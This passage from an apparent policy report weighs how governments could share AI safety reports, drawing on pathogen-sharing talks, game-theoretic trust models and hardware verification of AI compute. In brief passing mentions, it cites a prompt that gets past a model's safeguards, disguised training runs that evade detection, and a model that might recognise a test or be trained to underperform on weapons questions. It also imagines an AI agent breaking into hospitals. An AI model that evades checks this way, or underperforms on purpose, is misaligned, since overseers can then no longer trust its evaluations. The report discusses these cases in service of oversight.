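Individual companies can negotiate the percentages within a range of 5% to 20%. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, a share originally estimated at about $28 million a year. The money pays for laboratories and surveillance in countries that need them, so suppliers benefit even if no pandemic comes.

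There has been no flu pandemic since 2011, so nobody knows whether companies would deliver the vaccines on time or whether their governments would let the doses leave the country. Companies sign the contract to receive physical samples, but a company may be able to avoid signing by downloading the virus's genetic sequence and making a vaccine from that. This gap in the framework became more important as vaccine makers learned to work from sequences alone.

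### The unfinished annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 made the problem much larger. Chinese scientists put the virus's genome in a public database in early January 2020, and companies soon began developing vaccines. Rich countries then bought several times more doses than their populations needed. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, who said that countries in the global south now want "ironclad guarantees" of drugs and vaccines in return for samples or data. Wealthier countries mostly want fast, easy access for researchers.

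WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the terms for pathogen access and benefit-sharing to an annex, known as PABS. Countries cannot start ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the annex, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). Article 12 of the agreement already sets a target for sharing benefits. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of their production of relevant products, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article critical of the agreement.

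Negotiators missed their first deadline for the PABS annex, in May 2026, and received another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two proposals under discussion in July, one from the Africa Group and one from the EU. Both include a laboratory network coordinated by WHO, recognised databases and binding contracts. They differ on where samples and sequences should be kept, who may share them, and when the duty to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. In September they were still discussing whether to exclude influenza (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

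The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, though negotiators reported significant progress. They plan three more sessions, in January, February and March, and aim to finish before the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

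Some critics doubt that countries can use access to pathogens and their sequences as leverage. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that a manufacturer can often get the same pathogen or sequence elsewhere, that tracking who used which sequence may be technically impractical, and that conditions on access would slow research needed in a pandemic. Love would instead enforce benefit-sharing when a company applies for permission to sell a product, because governments have reliable power over manufacturers at that point.

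This objection applies even more strongly to AI safety information. Once Kenya reports that a certain Kiswahili prompt gets past a model's safeguards, every developer can use the report, and nobody could prove which of them trained on it. A developer may also find the weakness in its own logs. Kenya still deserves something in return for its work, and may stop doing the work if it gets nothing, especially if its annotators spend months on tests that mostly help foreign companies.

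Love's proposal fits AI better than a contract attached to each report. Governments could require developers to contribute to a shared incident database before selling to public hospitals and ministries, whether or not they had used any particular report. The flu framework's rule that companies pay half the cost of the network is a reasonable starting point. Countries that supply reports and local-language tests could get computing power, training for their evaluators and early access to repaired versions of a model.

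Governments should not bargain over urgent warnings. Indonesia had a just complaint when it withheld bird flu samples in 2007, but a country that held back news of an AI agent breaking into hospitals would put its neighbours' patients at risk, and probably its own. Governments could agree to send such warnings immediately and without conditions, and negotiate only over routine reports and test data, where a delay of a few months does much less harm.

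## Does trust have to come first?

Argentina and Brazil showed each other secret nuclear plants years before they accepted inspections. By contrast, American drug regulators relied on European inspectorates only after watching them at work. People who write about AI standards are similarly divided. Some say governments must trust each other before they share anything important, while others say trust begins with sharing. Still others would rely on technical checks or market power. Donald Trump rejects the goal of common rules.

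### How much trust does sharing take?

Suppose two governments each have a report on a dangerous weakness in an AI model. Each must decide whether to send its report to the other without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, and higher is better.

| | The other government shares | The other government withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 4 | 0 |
| **Withhold** | 3 | 2 |

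If a government thinks the other will share with probability p, sharing gives it 4p on average, and withholding gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Sharing is better only if 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. Both governments would rather exchange reports than receive one without sharing their own, but if each thinks the other is 60% likely to share, both will withhold and get 2 instead of 4.

If the report is less sensitive, so that a government sharing alone gets 1 instead of 0, the expected payoff from sharing is 1 + 3p and the threshold for p falls to 1/2. The same two governments would exchange this report, so how much trust they need depends on what they are sending.

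In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane asked why self-interested governments build international institutions when nobody can force them to comply. He argued that governments often miss agreements that would benefit both sides because each fears that the other is hiding something or will cheat. He compared this to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay a fair price for a good one. In his account, institutions help by supplying information about who keeps their promises and by bringing the same governments together repeatedly, so that cheating on one issue damages a government's reputation on others. Governments can therefore join without trusting each other, but they need a common interest, which Keohane did not think institutions could simply create.

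Repeating the exchange matters most when cheating is tempting. If getting the other's report without sharing were worth 5, each government would do better in a single round by withholding, whatever the other did. But if the exchange happens every month, and a government that has been cheated stops sharing for good, a cheat gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Sharing then holds as long as each government values next month at least a third as much as this one. This depends on the cheated government noticing, and a hidden AI incident may leave no trace abroad.

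Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A government can show that it is trustworthy by sending a costly signal, a gesture that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to make. Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union destroyed many more missiles than the United States did, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops. Western leaders who had discounted his speeches found these steps harder to dismiss.

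A gesture is good evidence of a government's honesty only if making it would harm a cheating government more than an honest one. A large sacrifice isn't enough, because a cheat may gain more from being trusted and so be willing to make it. Argentina took only a modest risk by showing Brazil its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, because it was not building a bomb there. If it had been, the visit would have been a disaster for Argentina. A government could send a similar signal about AI by letting foreign officials pick ten entries at random from its incident files.

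### Trust before sharing

Officials who handle secrets have good reason to want trust first, because they cannot take back a leak. Thurnherr would reserve unreleased models for trusted allies for this reason, and the FDA needed similar assurance before it sent trade secrets abroad.

For the most sensitive items, the game supports the view that trust has to come first. If sending model weights to a partner that leaks them and gives nothing back meant a loss of 20, the confidence needed to share would rise to 22/23, or about 96%, which few governments have in any partner.

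The argument that trust must come first is weaker for warnings, because withholding them is also dangerous. Requiring trust first also gives rival governments no way to start sharing, since each can wait for the other to prove itself trustworthy.

Who trusts whom also matters. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told Xi Jinping that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as both were in charge, The Straits Times reports. Days earlier, Trump's administration had tightened controls on advanced chips. Warmth between leaders may help to start an exchange, but an American engineer can't use it to judge whether a Chinese incident report is complete. Even well-earned trust between institutions doesn't last without checks. Aviation authorities had sound reasons to rely on the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes, but the agency had approved software it did not understand.

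### Starting with what costs little

Thurnherr also argues for sharing first. An institute that sends its partners low-risk material, such as incident definitions and test software, shows that it takes its responsibilities seriously, and the habit of working together could support closer collaboration later. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about Trump and Xi. He told The Straits Times that they might begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, because early results can "build more mutual trust".

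Kydd's theory suggests the objection that easy gestures prove little because unreliable governments can make them too. Suppose a government thinks there is a 55% chance that its partner is reliable, meaning that it will always share in return. An unreliable partner never shares sensitive reports but shares harmless ones 90% of the time to appear reliable. If the partner sends a harmless report, the government's confidence rises only to 58%, still short of the two-thirds it needs before it will send a sensitive one. If unreliable partners sent this kind of report only 40% of the time, receiving one would raise the government's confidence to 75%, enough for it to begin sharing sensitive reports.

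The first items governments exchange should therefore be safe to send but awkward for a government that has something to hide. A failed test of a domestic company's released model is a better choice than a glossary, because the foreign government learns from it that the sender is willing to embarrass its own industry. Harmless exchanges are still useful for learning whether a partner's staff are competent and responsive, and whom to call.

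### Checking instead of trusting

Wagman's proposal for a US–China pact that needs no trust relies on verification. In the sharing game, verification exposes a government that withholds. If detection and a penalty cut the payoff for taking a report without sharing one from 3 to 1, the trust needed to share falls from 2/3 to 2/5. Some trust is still necessary because a government that shares alone gets nothing.

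According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors have to confirm that a government has described the declared uses of AI chips accurately and that there are no undeclared uses. They could do this with functions inside the chips, taps that read the traffic between them, or sensors that measure things like power use.

Checks on known data centres are the most advanced. Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Inspectors could visit data centres now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, and power meters give a rough picture of activity. Software that reads such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperated. Ansari found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work, and no published false-alarm rate for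 detection by power use.

Some researchers have since begun to study disguised AI workloads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 chip and a data set in which some training runs are concealed within a declared job of serving users. The sensors measure only one chip, while a treaty inspection might have to cover a site with 100,000 chips.

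To rely on a security function built into an American chip, China would have to trust the American company that made it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors instead record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out of the data centre. They could later require the operator to show that its declared work produces traffic with the same fingerprints. A match would show that the site had done nothing undeclared, but not whether the declared work was allowed.

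Data centres that a government has not declared are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that researchers can mostly detect sites with at least about 10,000 H100-type chips if nobody is hiding them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips may escape detection if its owner actively hides it. The estimate of 10,000 rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

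These sizes matter because a small site can do the same training as a large one by running for longer. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages a third of that speed, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about five weeks, and 1,000 chips in about a year. Training the newest frontier models takes far more computation, but developers also learn to get the same capability from less.

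Sales records supply some of the missing information. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for.

Test runs are difficult to verify for a different reason. A second institute can repeat a test if it has access to the same model, but regulators in a buying country usually don't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate goal from locating chips. The test could run inside a sealed part of the chip, which would sign the result so that a foreign regulator could see which test had run and its score. Ansari's survey found that existing versions did not yet support work spread over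 many chips, which the largest models require. Even a genuine signature would show only that the test took place. The model might have recognised the test, or the developer might have trained it to do badly on questions about weapons.

Model identity is the easiest of these to check when the regulator can read the weights. Anyone can compute a fingerprint of an open-weight model and compare it with the one in a test report. With a closed model such as Heron, the institute could record the fingerprint of the version it tested, and the developer would have to prove that the hospital's servers run the same file. Without an inspection or trustworthy hardware, the only evidence would be the developer's word. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. Ansari judges that methods for proving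 how a developer trained a model still need research.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so a programme that began now would finish between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari recommends aiming for equipment that reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because a determined state could break any hardware.

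Verification also needs the consent of the government being inspected. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that it may be hard to produce evidence that all signatories trust. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other. Someone must also act on violations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that its mechanisms detect breaches but do not enforce anything, and suggests that checks on chip exports could serve as a trial for later AI agreements. That trial could begin without China's agreement, since American exporters are subject to American law.

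### Letting the market spread the rules

Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). When the EU sets a strict rule, companies often follow it worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. For example, Apple put the EU's compulsory USB-C charging port on iPhones everywhere, without foreign governments having to trust Brussels or negotiate with it.

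Bradford lists five conditions:

- a large market;
- officials able to enforce the rule;
- the political will to make it strict;
- a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers;
- a product that companies find hard or expensive to split by region.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected parts of the EU's AI rules to spread in this way. With frontier models, this is because a developer trains a model once, so a dangerous-capability test that it runs for Europe also covers the version sold in Brazil. Features built around the model are easier to vary by market. Apple, for example, kept its AI features off iPhones in the EU for months after launching them in the United States.

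In the sharing game, market power works like a reward. If sharing earned an extra 2 in sales, it would be the better choice whenever there was any chance of getting a report back. OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach after agreeing to the EU's code of practice, although no treaty between Washington and Brussels required it. American market power works too. A new rule would require data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get American licences for certain transfers of advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

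But the market spreads safety practices better than it spreads information. Japan may get a better-tested model because of the EU's rules, but confidentiality rules keep the test results with the developer and the AI Office. Companies can also leave a market, or build models only for their own use. Countries that rely on another government's rules have no vote when those rules change. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, for example, it weakened any pressure on companies elsewhere to prepare for them.

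### No common rules

Trump opposes common standards themselves. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, he then said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control and stifle it. Business Standard and the news agency text in Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites the White House press pool, have "robust" instead of "globalist". If he objects only to "globalist" rules, he could still accept strict American ones. In the pool's excerpts, he named no particular rule that he wanted to stop.

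He mainly argues that far-reaching international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. Others who share his view can add that officials know too little about AI to write good rules, and that a bad common rule is harder to correct than a bad national one. If governments try different approaches, they can at least compare the results. This objection is serious when even the testing institutes cannot say how often they miss a dangerous model.

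Xi takes the opposite position in public. Earlier in 2026 he called for AI to stay "always under human control", with more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he pressed for safeguards again at the White House in September. In the press reports of these statements, he does not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China also has a strategic interest in common rules, since limits on frontier development would most constrain the American companies in the lead. The proposals may still be sincere, but American officials have a reason to ask how China would prove compliance.

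Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the same summit that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk". The Medicare breach supports his view. Australians bore the consequences of an American company's mistake, and Australian regulators had no authority over how the company tested its agents. A country can reject common rules, but its companies' failures may still harm people in other countries.

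The United States also cooperates more than Trump's speech suggests. It agreed to the incident channel with China, and its testing centre remains in NAAIMES. After Shenzhen, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

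That last agreement is thin evidence against the strong reading of the precondition claim, even though it looks like a common rule between rivals who neither trust each other nor share information. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the rule. Refuting the claim would take evidence that both armed forces apply the rule, which outsiders cannot get.

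### What the order of events shows

| Answer | Events that fit it | Events that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Trust must come before sharing | The FDA accepted Sweden's inspections about three years after it first observed an audit there | Argentina and Brazil revealed secret plants in 1987–88, before either accepted inspections; American, Soviet and Chinese negotiators agreed on nuclear accident warnings within five months of Chernobyl |
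| Sharing low-risk information creates trust | Argentina and Brazil went from plant visits in 1987–88 to joint accounting in 1990 and inspections in 1992 | NAAIMES members have exchanged prompts and scores since early 2025, but none is publicly known to accept another's verdict in place of its own |
| Verification can replace trust | Argentina and Brazil brought in the IAEA because other countries would not take their word | Argentina proposed mutual inspections in 1985, and Brazil refused until years of visits had passed |
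| Market power can spread a standard | The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to it in 2026 | The same duties were in force in June 2026, but Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI, 84 days later |
| Governments should not seek common rules | The United States agreed to an incident channel with China in September 2026 while rejecting global rules | After the Soviet Union kept silent about Chernobyl, governments adopted a common duty to warn |

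The plants that Argentina and Brazil opened were among their most sensitive, so their case supports low-risk sharing less than it seems to. The case fits Kydd's idea of costly signals better.

The ASEAN network suggests that good relations are not enough. It still has no announced budget and no duty to act, and more trust among its members would not provide them.

The order of events doesn't prove cause, either. Relations between Argentina and Brazil were improving for other reasons too, so the two countries might have accepted inspections without the visits. The table also leaves out exchanges that failed quietly, since governments rarely publish them. The AI record covers only about two years, while South America took six years to get from the first presidential meeting to the first inspections, so it is too early to say that the institutes' exchanges have failed to build trust.
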